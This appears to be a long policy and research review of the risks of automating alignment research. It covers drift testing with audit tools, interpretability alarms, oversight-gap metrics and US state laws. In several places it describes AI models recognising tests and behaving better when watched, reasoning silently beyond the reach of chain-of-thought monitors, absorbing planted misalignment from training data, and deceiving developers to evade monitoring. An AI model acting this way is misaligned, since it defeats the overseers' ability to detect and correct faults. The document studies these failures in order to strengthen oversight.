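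Training an agent on human approval mainly removes the errors people notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The reports contain fewer errors than before, but a reviewer will now miss most of those that remain.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is secretly scheming and gives the test file a name the model can see, "scheming_test.py". Later, agents may produce arguments that people can't follow.

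Agents' mistakes are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. A developer could find no fault in any of the papers and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

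Anthropic's projects offer some support for these worries. None of the researchers had foreseen the tricks in the April project. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy were versions of one technique, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family, though human researchers also favor popular methods, and these agents had all read the same survey. But people did catch the April tricks, and expert reviewers easily rejected the agents' papers in Kirgis and Kapoor's experiment. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks later on.

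Counting the errors that people caught doesn't show how many they missed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more useful experiment, in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. The first team knows how many mistakes were hidden, so the experiment would measure the share that the second team missed.

### Work that people can check

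Chen and colleagues reply that fixing known failures is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. An agent's persuasive but mistaken argument makes no difference if the trained model still fails the benchmark.

That is a good answer for choosing between methods, but the benchmarks still depend on human judgement. For each candidate benchmark, the team read about 25 questions and 25 of a model's responses to decide whether it measured the right behaviour. Someone also has to decide whether good scores mean that a model is safe to release, and Bowkis and colleagues think people answer that kind of question badly. Chen's team says that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

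In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest kind to check is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where people only need to see whether a measurement improved. Normal science is harder because people have to interpret experiments, though they can test their interpretations with more experiments. The hardest to check is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can do little except think and argue.

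Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work on alignment, because people have a good record of judging normal science. He is more worried about conceptual work, which includes identifying new threats and making the overall case that a model is safe. He also points out that a developer can try again if a mistake spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, but may not get a second chance after a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous model.

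The August study belongs to the easiest kind, so its success is weak evidence about the hardest. But Carlsmith argues that automating the experiments would help with the rest, because agents could run huge numbers of tests on methods of supervision. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. Success would be some evidence that people can supervise work they could not judge unaided.

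In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) adds a category for direct work on making a particular model better behaved, and the Opus 4.8 trial fits it. He separates this work from research partly because a subtly misaligned agent could do different damage in each. Somebody reads the result of an agent's flawed experiment before acting on it, but flawed training data made by an agent can go straight into the next model.

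### Failures without a benchmark

The agents in the August study could improve only what the tests measured. In the toy calculation, their methods would reliably slow the growth only of traits that somebody had already named and measured. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before April 2025, and nobody would have built a benchmark for goblins, so an agent working from the company's list of tests would not have tried to reduce either one.

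Training against a list of known failures can encourage an unlisted one. Chen's team saw how this might happen when it ran agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring ten kinds of harm at once. The team rejected the method with the highest score, 48, because it had made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 22. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed for refusing too much. The researchers had expected this side effect and built a check for it before they started, and without that check the method that scored 48 would have won.

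Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements in behaviour survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would normally do next. If that later training rewards flattery, a model that has learned not to flatter may start doing it again.

Another problem is that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Hundreds of attempts are possible when each takes thirty minutes of training and a quick benchmark, but each attempt to fix such a failure would take much longer to test. Chen and colleagues worry, as Lermen does, that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

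Two proposals address failures that have no benchmark. One is to train a model to forecast which new failures the next generation will have, using the records of earlier generations to check its predictions. The other is to build a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which agents could then work on. Such a system could shorten the time between noticing a failure and fixing it from months to days, but someone would still have to notice the first few examples.

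## Testing whether a trained model has drifted

A developer has to compare a model with something, usually an earlier version, to notice that it has changed. The simplest method is to ask both versions the same questions. Other methods test the model in whole conversations or measure its internal activity.

### The same questions for every version

A fixed test set shows how often each version of a model gives an unwanted answer to the same questions. A developer can run it on every checkpoint, so a sudden rise also shows roughly when the change happened. In the self-distillation experiments, sets of harmful requests showed that the models refused less often after training, although their maths scores had hardly changed.

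In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used this method on commercial models. Specialists wrote 726 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, half of them with images. The team gave the prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated the answers. The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer rose from about 4–7% with GPT-4o to 26–27% with GPT-5, and from under 3% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19–20% with Sonnet 4.5.

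These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's summary gives much smaller rises of 8% and 10%, which don't match the rates it lists. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones', so a change of raters could also explain part of the difference.

Each prompt in this test was a single message, so the test can't reveal faults that appear only in longer conversations.

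### An audit with Petri

Petri, the auditing tool that Chen's team used, can test longer conversations. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. As Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains, an audit involves three models: the target being tested, an auditor that talks to it, and a judge. The phone company's developer could use them like this:

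1. The developer writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. It might ask for a customer whose bill has been wrong for three months and who gets angrier with every reply.
2. The auditor makes a plan, invents the customer, and writes the target's system prompt. It can also simulate tools, such as a billing database.
3. The auditor talks to the target for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier message and try another approach.
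4. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as flattery, and cites the messages behind each score. Petri has 38 built-in qualities, and the developer can add others, such as false promises about money.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Reading the transcripts can turn up behaviour that the scores don't explain. Early audits found models trying to report wrongdoing by the invented companies they worked for. In follow-up tests, Anthropic found that some models did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy.

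Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditor models, each of which ran 181 seed instructions on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per target. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds invite bad behaviour. To look for drift, a developer would therefore use the same seeds, auditor and judge to test the old and new versions of a model. Two audits of an unchanged model will still differ somewhat, because the auditor improvises.

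### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the phone company's old model makes a false promise in 0.5% of audit conversations and the new one does so in 1%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of conversations needed with each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

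Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, n is about 4,700, so the test needs about 9,400 conversations in total.

That is about thirteen times the 362 per model in Petri 2.0. An audit the size of Petri 2.0's would find, on average, about two false promises from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

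The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and the judge is always right. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the good conversations, the developer would need about 11,000 conversations with each model.

A more targeted test needs far fewer conversations. If a scenario led the old model to make false promises 20% of the time and the new one 40% of the time, about 80 conversations with each would be enough. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a companion tool that can help by generating many scenarios from a description of one behaviour. But results from such scenarios don't show how often ordinary customers would receive a false promise.

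### Checking the test itself

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026), a Stanford lecturer and not the Kaplan at Anthropic, checks a behavioural test much as a laboratory checks a scale. The study used two small models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

Kaplan measured drift as the change in the percentage of a model's replies that another model labelled as aligned. The tested model answered three sets of prompts. The first had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and tested self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks resources or influence that its task doesn't require. The second set, of the same size, tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third contained 35 harmful requests.

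Every version of each model answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. Across 40 such comparisons, the answers on self-interest differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Two of the 40 differences looked like real changes, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A rise from 0.5% to 1% is far too small for this test to detect. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

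The added questions have to be different, because replies to rewordings of one question tend to agree. That agreement made Kaplan's comparisons up to three times as variable. If the phone company's audit conversations overlapped as much, the developer would need up to 14,000 conversations with each model instead of 4,700.

To see whether the test would catch real drift, Kaplan trained versions of both models on 6,000 medical answers, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in self-interest compared with a version trained only on correct answers. Negative numbers mean less aligned answers.

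| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, a developer who tested Qwen only with reasoning on would find nothing wrong. But companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, and the model would then behave much worse. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. Nobody knows yet whether reasoning hides drift this well in larger models, and most of the results come from a single training run at each level.

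An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

### Monitoring traits inside the model

Developers who can see a model's internal activity can check it for drift before the model starts answering badly. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built an alarm that checks this activity during training to detect emergent misalignment. This happens when training on one kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

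The team chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they gave the original model some instructions to show it and others to show the opposite. The difference in average internal activity gave a direction for that trait, d. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated how far its average activity had moved in that direction:

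Δs = (h − h₀) · d

Here h is the model's average activity at the checkpoint and h₀ is its average before training. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, the direction for harmlessness was (0.6, 0.8), and training had changed the activity by (−0.5, −0.25). The result would be −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, a move away from harmlessness. A statistical model uses all seven results to predict how often the checkpoint will give misaligned answers, and raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

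Nghiem and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three training datasets they had not used to build the alarm. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were above the 6% line. The alarm missed four of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). A similar alarm that used only the training loss missed 47%.

The alarm rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the bad behaviour passed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. It is more useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural test, since it uses few resources.

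The alarm also worked much less well when conditions changed. These runs trained only small LoRA add-ons, and when the team retrained whole models, it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them at first and 16% after the team recalibrated it on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibrating didn't properly fix this. This matters especially for drift across generations, because a model that inherits a fault may have it from the start. The 6% line is also high, so a support model that made false promises in 1% of its answers would count as safe.

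Kaplan used the same team's published code on the medical models. Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in its training data, even when its answers with reasoning turned on hardly changed. But training on correct advice alone had already raised the reading, by about twice as much as the harmful advice then added. A single reading can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that it has become worse.

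The pattern across all seven traits is more informative. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The alarm missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

### SAHOO's drift index

*SAHOO*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), proposes a drift score for recursive self-improvement. They say their framework makes the preservation of alignment measurable and "systematically validated at scale". The experiment behind this claim is small, with Qwen3-8B revising its answers up to 20 times on 189 tasks in coding, maths and truthfulness.

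The Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the model's first answer:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each part of the index measures a difference in the text. "Distribution" is the change in the overall spread of recent answers, and "structure" covers features such as length and lists. Sahoo's team set the danger threshold at 0.44. The average index was 0.32 for coding, 0.33 for maths and 0.35 for truthfulness.

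The team also checked the answers against explicit rules and found no violations in coding or maths. In the truthfulness tasks it found 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident answers. The average index stayed below the danger line on those tasks too, so a low average doesn't mean that a model's answers are truthful. Changing one word can make an answer false, and correcting a bad answer may require rewriting all of it.

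The framework produced each "improved" version by giving the model a new prompt, and the paper describes no retraining. The experiment therefore shows that the text of repeatedly revised answers stayed fairly close to the originals, but it provides little evidence about whether faults pass into a new model's weights. The team ran no comparison without the safeguards, so it can't show that the safeguards prevented anything. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%.

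### Tracing a change to its cause

After finding drift, the developer still has to work out what caused it, or the next model may have the same fault. If the trait appeared during a run with 1,000 saved checkpoints and then stayed, the developer can test the middle checkpoint to see which half to search, then repeat. About ten tests would find the first checkpoint with the trait, although each test might need thousands of conversations if the trait is rare. The developer would then know which data and rewards were in use when the trait appeared, but not which of them caused it.

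If a trait is visible in the text, the developer can search the training data for it and compare how the reward signals scored answers with and without it, as OpenAI did with its creature words. These checks identify possible causes. To confirm that certain data is a cause, Kaplan recommends training the model once with that data and once without it, keeping everything else the same, and testing both versions. A developer could test a reward signal the same way.

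Retraining a large model to test one suspected cause would be very expensive. A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain, but it might not show the fault, because hidden traits often fail to pass between models with different starting points. Causes can also combine. OpenAI thought several changes had together made GPT-4o sycophantic. Testing every combination of just four changes would take sixteen versions of the model.

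Some methods, such as the prompt filter that misjudged some harmless requests for Phi-4, try to estimate the effect of training data without a full retraining. Kaplan describes another, called CANARY, which looks for signs of harmful training data in a model's internal activity. According to its developer, when less than 7.5% of the training data is harmful, the model's answers don't show it. If that is generally true, a model developer who waits for bad answers before checking the data will miss small amounts of contamination. That contamination might do no harm on its own, but later training could strengthen its effect.

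### Blind spots in the tests

Every behavioural test depends on someone having thought of the behaviour, or at least of a situation that would reveal it. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios to its library, but none of them would reveal a fault that appears only in a situation nobody has imagined. Keeping every transcript helps a little, because a developer who later learns of a new fault can search the old conversations for it.

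A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which can make a new version look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose both versions misbehave in 4% of the conversations they take to be real and in none of those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 10% of the tests and the new one recognises 60%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 3.6% to 1.6%, even though both versions behave the same with customers.

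Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a filter for implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. But the team worked from cases where a model stated its suspicion, and had no firm evidence about unstated suspicions.

Real materials also make audits harder to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, and the audits' score on a measure of this realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic audits had not greatly distorted that result.

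More realistic materials can't fully solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test from the situation itself. AISI built a test environment that models could not reliably tell from real use when doing ordinary tasks in it. When asked, however, the models could still reliably identify the alignment tests.

Recognizing a test doesn't always affect the result. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions as very obviously tests, but the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others.

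An auditor or judge model can also share the faults of the model it is testing, especially if both come from the same developer or one learned from the other's outputs. Anthropic reduced this risk in Petri 2.0 by using auditors from two developers and judges from three. But the developers may have trained those models on much of the same text, so the models could still miss some of the same problems.

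Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge is less of a problem when the aim is to detect change. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions of the model, the mistakes largely cancel. This works only if the developer keeps the same judge, rather than replacing it with each new model, and if the judge can recognise the change.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can help explain a fault. If the support model writes that the customer is angry and a refund will calm things down, the developer learns why it made a false promise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended checking such text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the ability to do this might easily be lost.

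AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers expected.

One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested.

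This makes successive model generations harder to compare. If the new model's reasoning contains fewer worrying sentences, the model may have improved, or it may now reach the same decisions without writing out the reasoning behind them.

A drifted model's reasoning can also look fine. In Kaplan's experiment, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice wrote aligned reasoning about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained on correct advice. It showed no sign of hiding bad intentions. Its drift became obvious only when it had to answer without reasoning first.

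## Measuring and reporting whether human review keeps up

Testing a model can show that it has changed, but not how much of the work behind it anyone checked. To find that out, a developer has to track what the agents did, who looked at it, and how many mistakes got through. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, and three US states have passed laws that cover some of the risks from models a company uses only internally.

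### Demand, capacity and the gap

The oversight gap is the difference between what Chan and colleagues call oversight demand, the amount the research needs, and oversight achieved, the amount it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, the amount the company could provide with its staff, their expertise and its monitoring tools. A company may not use all of its capacity. Suppose the phone company's developer employs four engineers who could check every scoring script, but tells them to skip the checks to meet a deadline. This widens the gap without changing the developer's capacity.

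Companies would disagree about how much oversight is enough, since review costs money and slows research. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether demand for oversight is rising or falling, rather than its absolute level. Demand rises if agents make more mistakes or produce more work than people, or if each new model is such a large step that every decision about it matters more, and it falls if agents prove more reliable than people.

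Automation can also reduce researchers' capacity to review code, because those who stop writing it may slowly lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. This loss is easy to miss. But a company can monitor everything an agent does, which few human employees would accept.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Companies would have to collect most of them, because outsiders can't see the work.

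| Metric | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Companies and outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and models may have trained on the answers |
| 2. Trials comparing people, agents and mixed teams | Companies and outside researchers | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| 3. Share of deliberately staged sabotage that oversight catches | Companies | Agents acting on instructions may behave unlike agents that misbehave unprompted |
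| 4. Tests for misalignment | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise the tests |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Companies and outside researchers | The fall may have causes other than AI |
| 6. Staff views on how much AI helps | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design | People misjudge their own productivity |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, perhaps reporting privately to governments | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
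| 8. How researchers divide their time | Companies, with tracking software | Hours don't show how carefully anyone read |
| 9. Defects in agents' work, grouped by level of review | Companies | It counts only the defects that someone finds |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, perhaps reporting privately to governments | Agents may avoid detection, and confusion can look like subversion |
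| 11. Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | Companies, or outsiders making rough estimates | Customer demand also changes the division |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Companies, perhaps reporting privately to governments | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
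| 14. What agents may do without approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with metrics 7, 8 and 14, which are the easiest to collect. Metric 9 takes the most work but is the most direct measure of whether oversight is keeping up. For this metric, a company would randomly sample agents' code changes, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. It would record whether a person had reviewed each item, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and when they were found.

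Measuring whether human review keeps up is difficult. People and agents often write parts of the same file, so the company needs a system for labelling who wrote what. Staff can usually agree that a program has a bug, but they may disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, and flaws may take years to discover.

### A laboratory with three times the code

A hypothetical example shows why no single metric is enough. A laboratory's agents submit 1,000 code changes a week, and its engineers spend 500 hours a week reviewing them. The agents then triple their output, but the review hours stay the same. In this example, 5% of changes contain a defect, and a reviewer catches 80% of defects when spending half an hour on each change but only 50% when spending ten minutes.

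| Each week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours of human review | 500 | 500 |
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Defective changes | 50 | 150 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 40 | 75 |
| Defects that get through | 10 | 75 |

The number of defects that get through is seven and a half times as high, but a manager could look at several of the metrics and see nothing wrong. Time spent on review (metric 8) hasn't fallen. The permission list (metric 14) still requires a person to approve every change, and a person still does. In the staff survey (metric 6), engineers truthfully report that they get much more done.

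The agents' code is exactly as good as before, but reviewers are missing more defects. They now find a defect in 2.5% of changes, down from 4%, so a careless version of metric 9 would even show an improvement in the code.

Counting defects discovered after review would reveal the problem, but with a delay. If half of the missed defects emerge within three months, the count eventually rises from 5 to about 38 for each week's changes. By then the laboratory may have trained another model with the faulty code. The count would never include faults in scoring scripts that cause no incident.

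The laboratory could find out sooner by having its best engineers reread a random sample of approved changes. The share with an undetected defect has risen from 1% to 2.5%. The engineers would need to reread about 1,200 changes from before the increase and 1,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At an hour each, that is nearly five weeks of the whole review team's time. The work could take longer, because even a careful second reading will miss some defects.

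To get back to ten missed defects a week without more human hours, an automated reviewer would have to catch 65 of the 75 that people now miss, or about 87%. Alternatively, the agents' defect rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7%.

A laboratory can improve review without adding review time by reading some changes more carefully than others. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 changes affect training data, scoring scripts or tests. Spending half an hour on each would use half of the review time and reduce the missed defects among them from about twelve to five. Reviewers would then have only six minutes for each of the other changes and would miss more defects there. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the laboratory has identified the changes that can affect a model's behaviour.

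Chan and colleagues warn that most of their metrics describe automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear late. The metrics can also change very little at an important moment. If people do only one remaining task, such as choosing the direction of research, handing it to agents would barely alter hours or spending but could greatly speed up progress.

### Understanding how a model was trained

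Metrics can show that review has weakened without saying how weak is too weak. In April 2025, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed a minimum based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. It has four parts:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, and the reasons for believing a system is safe, even when agents do the work.
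2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally.
4. They should protect their software well enough that outsiders, employees and AI systems can't steal it.

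Developers would need the first two by the time agents automate most internal research. They would need the other two by the time agents could rapidly reach catastrophic abilities with little human help, which Clymer and colleagues think may never happen.

The first measure matters most for drift. Clymer and colleagues were mainly worried about sabotage, but a developer who inspects the training data and experimental code could also find an honest mistake. They add that developers should not only know the facts but also fully understand how their models are developed. For example, in the case of the creature words, OpenAI knew that it was rewarding playful answers but not that this reward tended to favour mentions of goblins.

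It is unclear how a company would measure understanding. The indicators that Clymer and colleagues suggest, such as how much code agents write and how useful staff find them, measure automation instead. To check their understanding, the engineers in charge of a run could write down which kinds of answer they expect each reward signal to favour, then compare their predictions with a sample of the highest-scoring rollouts. A mismatch, such as finding answers about goblins after predicting wordplay, would need explaining.

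Clymer and colleagues also say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This rule is demanding because a company following it would have to test its reviewing models for drift before relying on their reports about other models.

The first two measures may already be due. Clymer and colleagues say a company should have them in place once it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If agents more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, as Kwa's disputed analysis suggests they may, the company would lose more than half of its output by giving them up, but probably half at most by laying off half of its staff. Clymer and colleagues did not intend companies to wait for this threshold before acting, because they expected most of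 the safety practices to take more than two years to prepare.

### What governments can't see

Governments know much less about this than the companies do. CSET found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Companies have little reason to spend money collecting figures that could embarrass them, and some of the information would help competitors. They may also select figures that attract investors.

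CSET's workshop considered several indicators both valuable and fairly easy to collect, including the pace of technical progress inside companies and researchers' impressions of what still needs a person. It also valued information on the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies give to agents, and on how often people review the work or step in. This information is harder to collect but bears more directly on the oversight gap.

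Another fairly easy indicator is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. This gap matters for drift across generations because if a company uses a new model for four months before releasing it, the model can help train its successor before any customer could notice odd behavior.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in November 2026 that such evidence has become more urgent because faster research could outpace the work of measuring models' abilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards. As AI systems do more of the research, each generation also has more influence on the next. AISI had warned the previous month, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks were now appearing during development, before any release. It plans to work out better practices with companies, and says it is not trying to make them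 compulsory.

CSET points out that more evidence may not bring experts to agree on how fast AI will improve, because they start from different assumptions about how research works. One expert may see a rise in automated coding as the beginning of runaway progress and another as just a faster way to write code, but both could still agree that nobody had reviewed the scoring code.

### What three state laws require

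Since January 2026, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), also known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer handles risks from internal use, including those "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

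A developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill made these summaries confidential and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the amended act, California's SB 53 and the Illinois law share one core template, which the firm expects to become a common model for other states. New York's duties on internal models are therefore probably close to California's.

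Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version under consideration in May 2026, set out how the audits would work. The auditor could see unredacted documents but might have to read them at the company's offices, without taking notes. The auditor would report on the company's internal controls and on whether the company had substantially complied with the law, and the company would publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill contained the same clause as SB 53 on models that get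 around oversight, and it required similar confidential summaries every three months. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* confirms that the final bill kept the annual audits and the duty to address internal use.

These laws apply to what happens inside the company, but they would not cover most drift. Both California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that increasingly flatters users would not meet that definition. A drop in review time from thirty minutes per change to ten would not meet it either, unless the company itself had identified the drop as a step towards a catastrophe.

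The Illinois bill also leaves a gap in public reporting. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to someone mainly for research or development doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model to write training data for years without publishing a report on that model.

The duty to report safety incidents is the closest match to Chan and colleagues' metrics. The Illinois bill gave developers 72 hours to report, among other things, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That covers part of metric 10, but it would not cover a habit that passed from one model to the next by accident.

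An audit could still help, because an independent auditor can check whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, such as having an engineer read every change to its scoring code. But a promise of only "appropriate human review" gives the auditor much less to check, so the law may give companies a reason to make vague promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, but how much auditors can verify will depend on how specific the frameworks are.

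### Proposals that go further

OpenAI says that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and it plans to keep publishing its own figures even without such a law. It also wants shared measurement standards, though it says it will balance openness against security and protecting its proprietary information. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist has separately called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

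Under a requirement to report progress toward self-improvement, a company could disclose how many hours its agents run and how often they succeed without revealing how much of their work a person reads. The requirement would be much more useful for detecting whether developers are losing track of what their training runs produce if it also covered review time and the defects that reviewers missed.

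Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that this would give the federal government a closer view of the process.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law that would make frontier developers assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could stop training it judged too risky. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

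Evaluators inside the laboratory could see what nobody can learn from a finished model, such as how long reviewers spend on each change and which warnings they ignore. The wait of 60 to 90 days would give the evaluators time to use what they found. It is roughly long enough for one thorough outside assessment, since METR's check of Anthropic in October took about 77 days.

A 90-day wait might not be enough to trace a subtle fault. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality about four months after launching GPT-5.1, so a 90-day wait after that launch would probably have ended before the company understood the model's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. An investigation with a deadline and a team of evaluators might have been faster, though nobody would have had much reason to delay a model over such a minor fault.

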